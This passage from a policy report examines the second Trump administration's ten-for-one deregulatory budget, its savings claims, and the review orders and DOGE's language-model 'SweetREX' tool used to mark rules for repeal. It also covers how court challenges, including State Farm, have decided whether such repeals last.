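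One reason is that agencies had eight months, and repealing a large regulation takes a full rulemaking. At least eight of EPA's 18 actions only extended or delayed a deadline, which earns little credit under OIRA's method.

The other reason is that much of the $211.8 billion may not be a saving in any ordinary sense. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, makes the most detailed case for this. Of the 646 actions, 428 did not change the Code of Federal Regulations, and most of the other 218 concerned programmes that had already ended. The Agriculture Department took credit for cutting tobacco rules whose programmes Congress had closed more than 20 years earlier. Homeland Security rescinded what looks like the biggest safety rule on the list, its anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants, but companies no longer had to follow them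 because their legal authority had lapsed in July 2023.

The centre is less convincing on the Treasury. It describes all 118 actions as something other than rulemaking and doubts that withdrawing obsolete tax notices could save $128.6 billion. But the list also includes a change to the requirement that companies report their true owners, which is a much more likely source of the savings. That requirement covered millions of small firms until the Treasury exempted American ones through an interim final rule in March 2025. OIRA has not published worksheets for individual actions, so outsiders cannot confirm where the savings come from.

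The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) gives a lower but still large estimate of net savings for the calendar year, $129.7 billion, mostly from two actions, and still calls 2025 the most deregulatory year in its database. The forum's *The Daily Dish* suggests that different periods and coverage probably explain the gap with the official figures, but finds the official ratio of 129 deregulatory actions to one regulatory action "hard to swallow at face value". The ratio counts all deregulatory actions, however small, but only significant new rules.

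The White House (2025) said the official total was more than $600 per American and exceeded the savings from all of Trump's first term. The $600 is the present value of savings that continue indefinitely. By OIRA's conversion, it equals a little over $40 a year.

OIRA's July regulatory plan listed 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the previous plan, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026). OIRA projected savings of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2026. Most of that would come from one EPA decision, which withdrew the finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and ended the emission standards for cars and trucks. Officials estimated that ending the standards would save more than $1.3 trillion. In September EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of the Biden administration's greenhouse gas rules for power plants and claimed over $300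 billion more in savings. By late October the agency was claiming more than $1.6 trillion in all, as WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026) reported.

The vehicle figure works like the invented example, but on a much larger scale. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, points out that it leaves out every benefit of the standards, and that by one of EPA's own calculations eliminating the standards could cost billions. The environmental law scholar Dan Farber (2026) calls EPA's claims "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*.

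No final official account for fiscal 2026 seems to be out yet. A later issue of the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) counts 70 deregulatory rules in 2026, with savings of $1.1 trillion, against 13 regulatory rules costing about $45.9 billion. Those savings are less than EPA's headline figure for the vehicle standards alone, and OIRA acknowledges that different methods can give different savings for the same rule. By any of these figures, though, environmental rules account for most of the money, which fits the first prediction.

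Trump ordered a review of the greenhouse gas finding on 20 January 2025, eleven days before he signed the budget order. The administration counted the repeal as a saving under the budget, but it had wanted the repeal anyway, so the repeal doesn't show that the budget put these rules at risk.

The effect on new rules may be larger, since the accounts don't include rules that agencies never propose. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, calls the budget a "nearly insurmountable" hurdle for new safeguards. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, compared with 70 in Biden's first year and 54 in Barack Obama's. There were only 23 in the first year of Trump's first term, under the milder two-for-one order.

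Agencies have still completed some expensive protections. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from a think tank that favours deregulation, sorts the 64 economically significant rules marked as completed in the July plan. Agencies labelled 25 of them deregulatory and 12 regulatory, and the other 27 were exempt or outside the scheme. The 12 include a requirement for rear seat-belt reminders and standards for large municipal waste incinerators. Among economically significant rules, then, the ratio of deregulatory to regulatory is about two to one, far below 129 to one.

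### Discrimination rules and the count

The list for fiscal 2025 supports part of the second prediction. Going by titles, roughly 30 of the 646 actions removed or changed rules and guidance against discrimination. Fifteen of Labor's 26 actions withdrew guidance from the office that polices discrimination by federal contractors, on subjects such as pay analysis and criminal records. Justice withdrew five documents on access for disabled people, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency withdrew at least four on fair lending. Together, these three agencies recorded 53 actions and $3 million in savings. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's change to its fair housing regulation may account for larger savings, because the department claimed $2.4 billion across 14 actions and did not publish the breakdown.

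So removing discrimination rules did mainly count toward the required number of offsets, but that requirement did not force agencies to remove them. Agencies needed 50 offsets for five regulatory actions and produced 646. The Labor Department issued no regulatory action that year, so it needed none. As with greenhouse gases, the policy decision came before the offset credit. Most of the contractor guidance explained Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order on equal opportunity, which Trump had revoked ten days before he signed the budget order.

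The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal enforcer of job discrimination law, recorded no action of either kind. The Uniform Guidelines therefore did not change in the first year of the ten-for-one budget.

The credit does have value, because Labor can keep it. Its 26 actions would meet the required number of offsets for two significant new rules on any subject, but not the required cost savings. A future labour secretary who wanted a new rule would therefore have a reason not to reverse the withdrawals, and an agency short of offsets would find it easiest to withdraw more guidance of this kind. The second prediction won't really be tested until an agency runs short.

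### What a federal AI safety regulation would owe

A federal regulation that required AI developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents would almost certainly count as a regulatory action. It would raise novel legal and policy issues, and a rule that does so is significant even if it costs little. OIRA can exempt very small costs, but the example Clark gave was a rule costing $50,000 in total.

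The national security exemption is narrower than it sounds. Under Clark's guidance, the analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. OIRA and the agency must also agree that a binding rule qualifies for the "good cause" exception to notice and comment. A duty to report models that could help someone build a biological weapon might meet the first condition, but it would fail the second if the agency took public comment in the normal way. The agency would have to claim good cause instead, and a court can reject that claim. Export controls on AI, such as the Commerce Department's planned new framework, fit the foreign affairs exemption more easily.

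Without an exemption, the agency would need ten deregulatory actions and enough savings to cover the rule's cost. A rule costing developers $10 million a year from 2027 would need about $117 million in savings. The rule would also have to appear in the government's published regulatory plan or get the budget director's written approval, which a hostile White House could refuse. If Congress required the rule by a fixed date, the agency could issue it first and find the offsets later, but it might not be allowed to do the same for any extra provisions it chose to add.

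The difficulty would vary absurdly between departments. Commerce, whose standards institute works on AI testing, ended fiscal 2025 with nine actions and no savings, so it was one action and the full $117 million short. Homeland Security had 32 actions and $47.7 billion in savings, largely, it seems, because it had cancelled chemical-plant standards that were no longer in force. On paper, those savings would offset new rules costing about $4 billion a year, if the budget director let the department use them.

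Once in force, the AI regulation could itself be repealed to offset someone else's new rule. Repealing it would free only $10 million a year in an agency's regulatory budget, much less than repealing a major pollution limit would, but it would still count as one of the ten repeals.

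## How do agency inventories pick rules for repeal?

An agency that must find ten offsets usually searches its own rules for them. In such an inventory, the officials who wrote the rules, or their political superiors, choose the candidates for repeal. Barack Obama ordered a government-wide inventory in 2011, and Donald Trump ordered others in 2017 and 2025. In 2011 agencies mainly asked whether a rule worked. In 2017 they looked mainly at jobs, cost and age, and in 2025 mostly at whether they had ever had the legal power to issue the rule.

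| | Executive Order 13563 (2011) | Executive Order 13777 (2017) | Executive Order 14219 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Agencies, which sent their plans to OIRA | A task force of senior officials in each agency | Agency heads, with the budget director and DOGE staff |
| Main test | Does the rule work? | Does it cost jobs or money, or is it out of date? | Does the agency have the legal authority? |
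| First deadline | 120 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Rules named | More than 500 planned changes | No government-wide total | Lists not published |
| Rules changed | Most finished reviews led to some change | Not tracked separately | Not tracked separately |

### The inventories of 2011 and 2017

Obama's order told agencies to look for rules that were "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". The word "insufficient" matters most for safety, because it let agencies use the review to strengthen rules. The plans of August 2011 included changes that loosened rules and changes that strengthened them. EPA exempted milk tanks from its oil-spill rules, which had covered them because milk contains fat. In 2012 OSHA moved chemical warning labels to an international system, which it expected to save employers money and prevent 43 deaths a year. In 2014 GAO found that most of the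 finished reviews had led to changes, though many were clarifications or corrections. The order is still in force, and the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025), which opened the Trump administration's list of planned rules, cites it.

The 2017 order set up the machinery for Trump's two-for-one budget. Each agency appointed a regulatory reform officer and a task force to recommend rules for repeal, replacement or modification. The task forces were to look for rules that

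- cost jobs or held back hiring
- were outdated, unnecessary or ineffective
- cost more than they were worth
- conflicted with other regulatory reforms
- relied on data that outsiders could not check
- carried out presidential orders that a president had since cancelled.

None of these tests covers a rule that is too weak, so a safety rule could only be weakened, repealed or left unchanged. Large, well-documented benefits were a good defense under the cost test, though.

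The order did not require agencies to publish what their task forces recommended, so there is no total to compare with Obama's 500. The budget accounts for fiscal 2018 show 176 deregulatory actions, but not which ones began with a task force. Guidance was the easiest to cut. In October 2017 the Education Department withdrew 72 guidance documents on the education and rehabilitation of people with disabilities, calling them outdated, unnecessary or ineffective.

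Biden abolished the task forces on his first day in office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, according to *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025), a dated list of the new administration's directives kept by the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. A month later, Trump ordered a different kind of search for rules to repeal.

### The seven classes of 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14219 on 19 February 2025. It gave agency heads 60 days to review all their regulations, including guidance, with the budget director and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit then led by Elon Musk. The text of the order, the White House's *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), lists seven classes of suspect rule.

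| Class of rule | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| Unconstitutional, or raising serious constitutional difficulties | Legal authority |
| Based on an unlawful delegation of legislative power | Legal authority |
| Based on anything but the best reading of the statute | Legal authority |
| Socially, politically or economically significant, without clear authority from Congress | Legal authority |
| Significant private costs that public benefits do not outweigh | Costs against benefits |
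| Harmful to the national interest, for example by impeding innovation or energy production | Economic policy |
| Unduly burdensome for small business and an obstacle to enterprise | Economic burden |

Four of the seven classes concern legal authority, and only one requires comparing costs and benefits. The hypothetical solvent limit in the last section has benefits three times its cost, so it would easily pass that comparison. It could still fall into one of the legal classes, where the number of workers it protects doesn't matter.

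Safety rules are fairly vulnerable to this kind of test because Congress can't foresee every dangerous machine or chemical, so it tends to give safety agencies broad powers and let them set the particular standards. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes a pending case in which Texas trade associations argue that OSHA's statute is so open-ended that the agency has no constitutional power to issue safety rules at all. That argument would put all of OSHA's safety rules in the "unlawful delegation" class. Courts have rarely accepted such arguments, but officials can list a rule without waiting for a court to decide. Discrimination rules face a different legal attack, mostly over disparate impact, which was the subject of a separate review that Trump ordered in April 2025.

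Being listed also came closer to having a direct effect under this order than under any earlier list. Agencies were to give low priority to enforcing rules that departed from the best reading of a statute. Agency heads had to decide whether current enforcement of each listed rule was lawful and consistent with administration policy, and end, case by case, any proceedings that failed either test. A listed rule could therefore go unenforced without a proposal, public comment or any change to the official code. The White House made this subject to agencies' "paramount obligation" to meet their legal duties and protect public safety. That condition gives safety rules some protection that discrimination rules lack, although the agency head decides how much.

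Nobody outside the government can say how many rules the agencies listed. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, asked the budget office for the lists on 18 April 2025, two days before they were due. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the office had released nothing by 10 July, when the group sued. GAO could follow up on the 2001 list because OIRA had published it, but nobody can do the same for the 2025 lists unless they are made public.

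### Repeal without asking first

On 9 April 2025, before the lists were due, Trump told agencies what to do with them in the White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*. It names ten Supreme Court decisions that agencies should test their rules against first. They include *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance. Only *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) is mainly about cost. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which struck down race-conscious university admissions, is the most relevant to discrimination rules.

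Agencies were to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without notice and comment wherever the law's "good cause" exception allowed. Trump argued that enforcing an unlawful rule is plainly contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. Agencies also had to send OIRA a one-page explanation for every rule they had placed in a suspect class but decided to keep. Keeping such a rule therefore took extra paperwork that no earlier inventory had required in this form.

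OIRA followed with two sets of instructions. In May, *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (Clark, 2025) set out the factors to consider under each of the ten cases. In October, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions with a factual record, and to 14 for repeals of "facially unlawful" rules, according to Dobkin and colleagues. According to Notice & Comment, the October memo also casts doubt on whether a cost-benefit analysis is worth doing in such cases. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA who now directs the GW centre, worried about the loss of "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability".

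The good-cause argument is the weak point. According to a critique on Notice & Comment, the theory is flawed because it would let an agency skip comments whenever it believed an earlier rule was unlawful. People often dispute whether the earlier rule is unlawful, and they would normally do so during the comment period. One of the ten listed cases also weakens the memorandum's argument. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution plan because EPA had not properly answered an objection raised in the comments.

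Relying on *Loper Bright* to repeal a rule is also risky, because the decision requires judges to interpret the statute themselves. They owe no more deference to an agency's new view that its rule is illegal than to its earlier view that the rule was legal. Dobkin and colleagues report that, in early cases, the government has won about half of such disputes over statutes, down from about 70 percent before the decision.

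### Expiry dates for energy rules

Trump signed a second directive on 9 April, covering only energy. Executive Order 14270, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, required ten federal bodies to add expiry dates to their rules by 30 September 2025. Existing rules would lapse one year after the change took effect, and new ones within five years. An agency could extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, but only after seeking public comment on its costs and benefits and finding that an extension was warranted. Agencies could not enforce a lapsed rule. Expiries and extensions do not count towards the ten-for-one budget.

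Expiry dates reverse the usual position, in which a rule stays until someone repeals it. On paper, the safety stakes are high, because the order covers every regulation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued under the Atomic Energy Act, including its reactor safety rules. It also covers every rule that the bureau responsible for policing offshore drilling safety has issued under the main offshore drilling statute. The order leaves out permitting systems that statutes authorise, and it applies only as far as the law allows. This last condition is a major limit, because adding an expiry date changes a rule and so needs a lawful procedure and a reason.

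The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, initially applied the most drastic of the 2025 directives only to rules it described as outdated and unnecessary. The executive order covered everything FERC had issued under three statutes, but FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled "Zero-Based Budgeting To Unleash American Energy"* added conditional expiry dates only to "certain regulations" in twelve parts of its code. FERC used a direct final rule, a shortcut for uncontroversial changes that, according to Ballotpedia, takes effect automatically unless significant adverse comments arrive. The rule was due to take effect on 5 December 2025.

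### Software that recommends deletion

DOGE's answer to the volume of work was a tool built on a large language model. Records from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained, show how it worked. They call it SweetREX, after a DOGE associate named Christopher Sweet, and one slide describes it as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". The *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), as the released file is titled, sets out these steps:

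1. For each section of a regulation, the software collects the text of the statutes that the official code cites as authority for it.
2. The model compares the section with those statutes, following instructions of more than 8,000 words. It reports whether the statute requires the section, and which sections or clauses to delete.
3. Staff go through the results in a spreadsheet, with one row for each section, and agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise.
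4. The software drafts the repeal, sorts the public's comments into groups of similar arguments, and drafts the final rule for staff to edit.

The instructions listed nine criteria. Seven follow the classes in the February order. The other two cover rules that merely restate a statute and rules that treat people differently by race, "regardless of intent".

The guide described deletion as "the default case". Employees were asked for three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the software had marked as lacking a statutory basis, but only about one sentence to delete a section it had marked as required. Staff made the final decision, and could keep a section because it was essential to a programme's work. But agreeing with the software saved time, which gave anyone with several hundred rows to review an obvious reason to do so.

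The larger problem is the criteria the model had to apply. Its first test was whether a statute requires a rule, but the legal question is whether a statute authorises it. Many lawful rules would fail the software's test. Congress tells safety agencies to set standards and seldom lists them, so most individual standards are authorised but not required. Three of the nine criteria concerned costs and burdens, but the documents DOGE supplied to the model were statutes, with no accident records or estimates of benefits. The model would have had to judge costs and burdens from the text of the rule and its training. The slides listed "complex economic impact" for a later version.

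The published totals describe plans and recommendations. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing documents that the Washington Post obtained in 2025, reports that DOGE aimed to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations, mark about 100,000 for deletion, and eliminate those by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. DOGE's AI tool had already produced decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. The news report *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create 'delete list' of federal regulations* adds that, according to DOGE, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used the tool to write "100% of deregulations".

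OIRA, however, credits HUD with only 14 deregulatory actions in fiscal 2025 and lists the consumer bureau among the agencies with none. The 14 actions could be consistent with the 1,083 decisions, because one action can delete many sections. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a source familiar with the HUD records said they do not show whether the department wrote or rescinded any rule because of the tool. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool.

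The evidence of errors is thin and comes mainly from one unnamed HUD employee, who told the Post that the tool had made several mistakes. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* quotes the employee on "a couple places" where the software wrongly judged language to be outside the statute. HUD replied that the tool was meant to supplement staff judgement, not replace it. No one seems to have published an error rate. Language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the misreadings may be easier to fix than the first test. A better model given the same test would still mark lawful safety rules for deletion, probably more consistently.

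DOGE also claimed the software would cut staff time by 93 percent. FedScoop reports an estimate of 2.4 hours for handling more than 100,000 comments, compared with 36 hours by hand. A former Labor Department employee called the 36-hour baseline "wildly incorrect", saying that reading the comments often took weeks even on rules the department was hurrying. If that is right, the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed, but the people promoting it did not know how long the work took.

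### What agencies had repealed by late 2026

Agencies had repealed far less than DOGE planned.

| Measure | Figure | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations DOGE planned to eliminate | about 100,000 | Target for January 2026 |
| Deregulatory actions in the official plan | 702 | July 2026 |
| Major deregulatory rules still in progress | 74 | July 2026 |
| Major deregulatory rules completed since the previous agenda | 20 | July 2026 |
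| Final rules that reduced some burden | 481 | June 2026 |
| Repeals and rescissions among those 481 | 203 | June 2026 |
| Fall in the number of words in the federal code | 0.57% | June 2026 |

The figures for major rules come from the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), where "completed" can include proposals that an agency dropped. The last three rows come from *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (McLaughlin, 2026), an early audit by an economist at the Hoover Institution and the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns against regulation. His team sorted 2,334 final rules from roughly the first year of the term by what their text did, regardless of the agency's label. None of these counts separates rules that came from the 60-day lists, so they measure the whole deregulatory effort and set a rough upper limit on what the inventory achieved.

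Much of the output was tidying. McLaughlin's example is a part of the code belonging to NOAA, the ocean and weather agency, that contained only a cross-reference to its parent department's rules on public records. Deleting it shortens the code but has no practical effect. The GW centre had found the same pattern in the fiscal 2025 accounts. Another 128 of the audited 481 were delays, which leave the rule on the books. Agencies had estimated dollar savings for only 13 of the 481, totalling about $700 million a year, or about $10 billion in present value by OIRA's method. That total is a minimum, since the other 468 had no estimate.

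Few repeals had large effects, and most of those were environmental. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) attributes all but about $18 billion of the net savings for fiscal 2026, up to early July, to the repeal of the greenhouse gas finding for vehicles. The power-plant repeal that EPA completed in September was expected to save another $9.6 billion when the agency proposed it. In that proposal, EPA argued that the plants' emissions did not "contribute significantly" to dangerous air pollution and so fell below the Clean Air Act's threshold for limiting them.

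Safety rules appear throughout the plans but make up a small part of what agencies finished. Of the 481 rules in the audit, McLaughlin classed 55, or 11 percent, as trading safety or environmental protection for lower costs. The Transportation Department had the most entries marked deregulatory, with 285 in the American Action Forum's *The Trump Administration's Spring 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) and 230 a year later. Its finished actions in fiscal 2025 saved almost nothing, which suggests it started with small ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed or withdrew 28 actions of all kinds between the two agendas, among the most of any agency.

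The major rules that agencies still hoped to finish by the end of September 2026 included both repeals and new requirements. American Action Forum lists a Labor Department plan to remove what was left of its Covid-19 rule for health workers, saving $23 million, and a plan to rescind the equal opportunity regulations for federal contractors, saving $7 billion. It also lists a rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to the government, at a cost of $1.3 billion. Congress required that rule in a 2022 statute, so the tests in the February order gave officials little ground for abandoning it, and it could qualify for an exemption from the ten-for-one budget as a homeland security measure.

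## What decides whether a listed rule is repealed, and whether the repeal lasts?

Agencies finish far fewer repeals than they plan, and courts undo many of the ones they finish. In Trump's first term, the government won only 23 percent of the court cases over its regulatory changes, compared with a normal rate of about 70 percent. But most major rules never get to court, and many repeals probably don't either, because nobody with a good legal argument and the money to make it objects. If a repeal is still in litigation when the presidency changes hands, the new administration may stop defending it.

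### The car restraint rule

Reagan's car list of April 1981 included a rule requiring passive restraints, devices that protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Car makers could install either airbags, which inflate on impact, or automatic seatbelts, which are fixed to the door and in place once it shuts. The rule already had a complicated history, and the U.S. Supreme Court counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1983).

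| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The Transportation Department requires seatbelts in all cars, but too few people wear them |
| 1972 | The department requires passive restraints for front seats from August 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress bans a stopgap that kept cars from starting until the belts were fastened, and gives itself a veto over later rules of this kind |
| 1976 | Gerald Ford's transportation secretary suspends the requirement, expecting public resistance |
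| 1977 | Jimmy Carter's secretary brings it back, for large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by 1984 |
| 1979 | A federal appeals court upholds it |
| 1981 | Reagan's secretary reopens the question, and the road-safety agency delays the rule and then rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the rescission unlawful |
| 1984 | The department issues a new version |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags by statute |

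The agency said it rescinded the rule because it could no longer count on even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. It did not argue that the technology had stopped working. In 1977 it had assumed that car makers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and people could unhook most of these and leave them unhooked. The agency did not want to impose costs of about $1 billion for such an uncertain gain, and it feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against car safety rules in general.

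The car insurer State Farm and an association of independent insurers sued. They won in the appeals court in 1982, and the Supreme Court decided the case in June 1983.

The justices first held that a repeal faces the same arbitrary-and-capricious review as a new rule. The car makers' association wanted the looser test that applies when an agency declines to make a rule. The Court refused because the safety statute treats "revoking" a standard in the same way as "establishing" one, and because an agency that drops a rule is reversing its earlier judgement about how to carry out the law. It accepted that circumstances change, but saw no more reason to expect the changes to call for less regulation than for more. It also rejected the appeals court's stricter test, which demanded "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" because Congress had seemed to favour the rule.

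Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion, then said that an agency fails that test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

Here the agency still believed that airbags worked, but it had not written one sentence about requiring them. All nine justices agreed that if people were going to unhook automatic belts, that was a reason to stop accepting those belts, not to abandon the whole requirement. Lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court would not consider reasons the agency itself had not given.

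The justices split 5 to 4 on seatbelts. Field data supported the rule. In Volkswagen Rabbits, 34 percent of people with manual belts wore them, compared with 84 percent of people with automatic belts. The agency discounted this because the Rabbits had a device that discouraged people from unhooking the belt and their buyers were not typical. The majority let the agency make that judgement, although belt use had also risen from 31 to 70 percent in 1980 Chevrolet Chevettes, which had no such device. But the majority objected that the agency had overlooked inertia, since a forgetful driver goes without a manual belt but stays protected by an automatic one until somebody deliberately unhooks it. The Court said that uncertainty can justify a repeal, but that an agency has to explain the evidence it has and, in general, why it did not look for more.

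William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices, thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. He observed that its new view seemed to follow from the election of a president of another party, and called that "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing costs and benefits. He added in a footnote that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes. The four would have let a president's priorities decide the matter wherever the evidence was doubtful, and the Court later moved partway toward that view.

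The Court sent the question back to the agency without putting the rule back into force, and accepted that there were grounds for suspending it in the meantime. The agency could have repealed the rule again with better reasons, but the department instead issued the 1984 version, after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, according to a Justice Department brief. The timetable was a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to another Justice Department brief.

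So all new cars got passive restraints about six years later than the 1977 rule intended. In 1980 the agency estimated that restraints would save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them. The delay put only part of that benefit at stake, since old cars stay on the road for years, but an unlawful repeal can clearly do a lot of harm before a court rules on it. The 1991 statute, which applied to all new cars from the 1998 model year, took the decision away from the agency.

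### How often the government loses

*State Farm* was unusual for its time, because courts mostly sided with agencies. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, reviews earlier studies covering several decades and puts the normal government win rate at about 70 percent. Davis Noll, then litigation director of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school, also followed 278 cases over the first Trump administration's regulatory actions.

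| Subject of the case | Government wins | Cases | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, energy and natural resources | 34 | 139 | 24% |
| Immigration | 5 | 48 | 10% |
| Housing, public safety, worker protection and discrimination | 12 | 42 | 28% |
| Any action that loosened a rule | 13 | 79 | 16% |
| All cases | 65 | 278 | 23% |

The groups overlap, and the one that includes discrimination covers too many other subjects to show much about discrimination alone. Cases about loosening rules had a below-average win rate, and cases about delaying rules had the lowest, at 6 percent.

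The government's most common fault was exceeding its legal powers or breaking a statute, which it did in 63 percent of the cases it lost in court. It explained its decisions poorly in 42 percent and skipped notice and comment in 14 percent, and some losses involved more than one fault. The government won 45 percent of the time before judges appointed by Republican presidents and 16 percent before Democratic appointees. Even 45 percent is low, because in earlier studies judges who shared the administration's politics upheld agencies about 70 percent of the time or more.

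Counts of the Trump administration's court wins vary with the date and method. Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* found one win in 19 cases in 2018. The institute's tracker, which treats parallel suits over the same rule as one, had reached 28 wins in 165 cases by December 2020, or 17 percent, according to a fact brief by Taylor (2020). Both rates are far below 70 percent.

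### Are the lawsuits a fair sample?

An advocacy group with a small legal budget will challenge the repeals it expects to overturn, so a low win rate for the government might only mean that its opponents chose their cases well. A legally weak repeal also stays in effect if nobody challenges it.

*Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, avoids part of this problem by starting from every major rule issued since 1996, whether or not anyone sued. Nearly 79 percent never went to court. Under Clinton, opponents challenged 16.8 percent of major rules, and courts upheld 63 percent of those. In Trump's first term, opponents challenged 28 percent, and courts upheld 32 percent of those. Agencies therefore lost in court on about 6 percent of all major rules under Clinton and about 19 percent in Trump's first term, so roughly four in five survived the courts even in the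 worst period the study covers.

These figures cover major rules of every kind, and a controversial repeal is surely more likely than an average rule to be challenged in court. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole fall in the government's win rate to which cases challengers chose. They were selective under Clinton too, and when they sue more often, they should bring some weaker cases. That should raise the government's win rate, but the rate halved.

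The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Biden Rules Through 2023* (2024) reports that courts had upheld 40.7 percent of the Biden administration's major rules. That is well below the 70 percent benchmark, though the report warns that comparisons may mislead while cases are pending. If the figure holds up, courts have become harder on agencies generally, and the first Trump administration did only somewhat worse than the Biden administration on major rules.

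Davis Noll's choice of cases affects her results too. She left out suits that judges dismissed because the plaintiffs had no right to sue or had gone to the wrong court, decisions not to enforce a rule that no court can review, and rules that Congress rejected under the Congressional Review Act. In most of those cases the administration got what it wanted. She also describes agencies issuing a series of short-lived actions to avoid a ruling. In 2017, for example, EPA suspended a rule on methane from landfills for 90 days, one day after states' plans were due. But she counted cases in which an agency backed down after being sued, which earlier studies ignored, and without them the administration's win rate would be 26 percent.

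In 2020, EPA published its own list of cases, which showed a winning record. In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Winning Record, but Some Attorneys Dispute Its Numbers*, one critic of the list suspected environmental groups of "cherry-picking" as well. William Buzbee, a law professor at Georgetown, thought a fair count should focus on cases that affect pollution levels and nationwide regulation. That seems right for anyone interested in durability, but somebody then has to decide which cases matter.

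### The rules that Bush froze in 2001

A freeze on rules when the president changes gives a less selective sample than lawsuits do, because it covers every rule that has not yet taken effect. On 20 January 2001 George W. Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to postpone such rules for 60 days. GAO's *Regulatory Review* (2002) tracked the 371 final rules subject to his instruction.

Agencies delayed 90 of the 371 rules, and the auditors found no sign of a delay for the other 281. Of the 90, 67 took effect after a delay of no more than 60 days and eight after a longer one. The other 15 had still not taken effect a year after Card's memorandum. By then, agencies had withdrawn one rule outright, replaced three and altered nine.

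Many of the rules were routine. Officials had agreed early on to let through aircraft safety orders and drawbridge schedules, which helps explain why the Transportation Department delayed only 15 of its 132 rules. The 90 delayed rules are a better guide to real disputes, and 83 percent of them were in effect within the year.

Five of the 90 rules were also on OIRA's high-priority list of 2001. At least three of those five (the arsenic limit, the roadless rule and the standard for air conditioners) were still not in effect a year later, compared with at most 12 of the other 85. Listed rules seem to have been delayed more often, although the numbers are tiny and both listing and delay probably reflect how much industry disliked the rule.

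But none of the three was gone for good, so a count that stopped in January 2002 would have got all three wrong. EPA kept the arsenic limit, and the roadless rule was still in force when the Forest Service proposed to rescind it in 2026. The Energy Department weakened the air-conditioner standard, but in 2004 a federal appeals court restored the stricter level in *NRDC v. Abraham*, because the energy statute forbids the department to lower a published standard.

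The agencies had not asked for public comment before any of the initial delays. They mostly argued that a delay was only procedural or that they had good cause to skip public comment. The government's record on delays in Trump's first term suggests that courts tend to reject such delays when somebody sues. A rushed process can also get the original rule blocked. Two days before the roadless rule was due to take effect, a judge in Idaho blocked it because the Clinton administration's comment period had been "grossly inadequate".

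### What *Fox* and *Loper Bright* change

Under *FCC v. Fox*, an agency can drop a rule more easily if its priorities have changed than if it has to contradict its own earlier factual findings. The Interior Department's repeal of limits on fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas from rock, is an example of the easier case. A federal judge in California upheld the repeal in 2020, finding some evidence for the department's new view of the environmental effects and holding that the department could give more weight to cutting costs.

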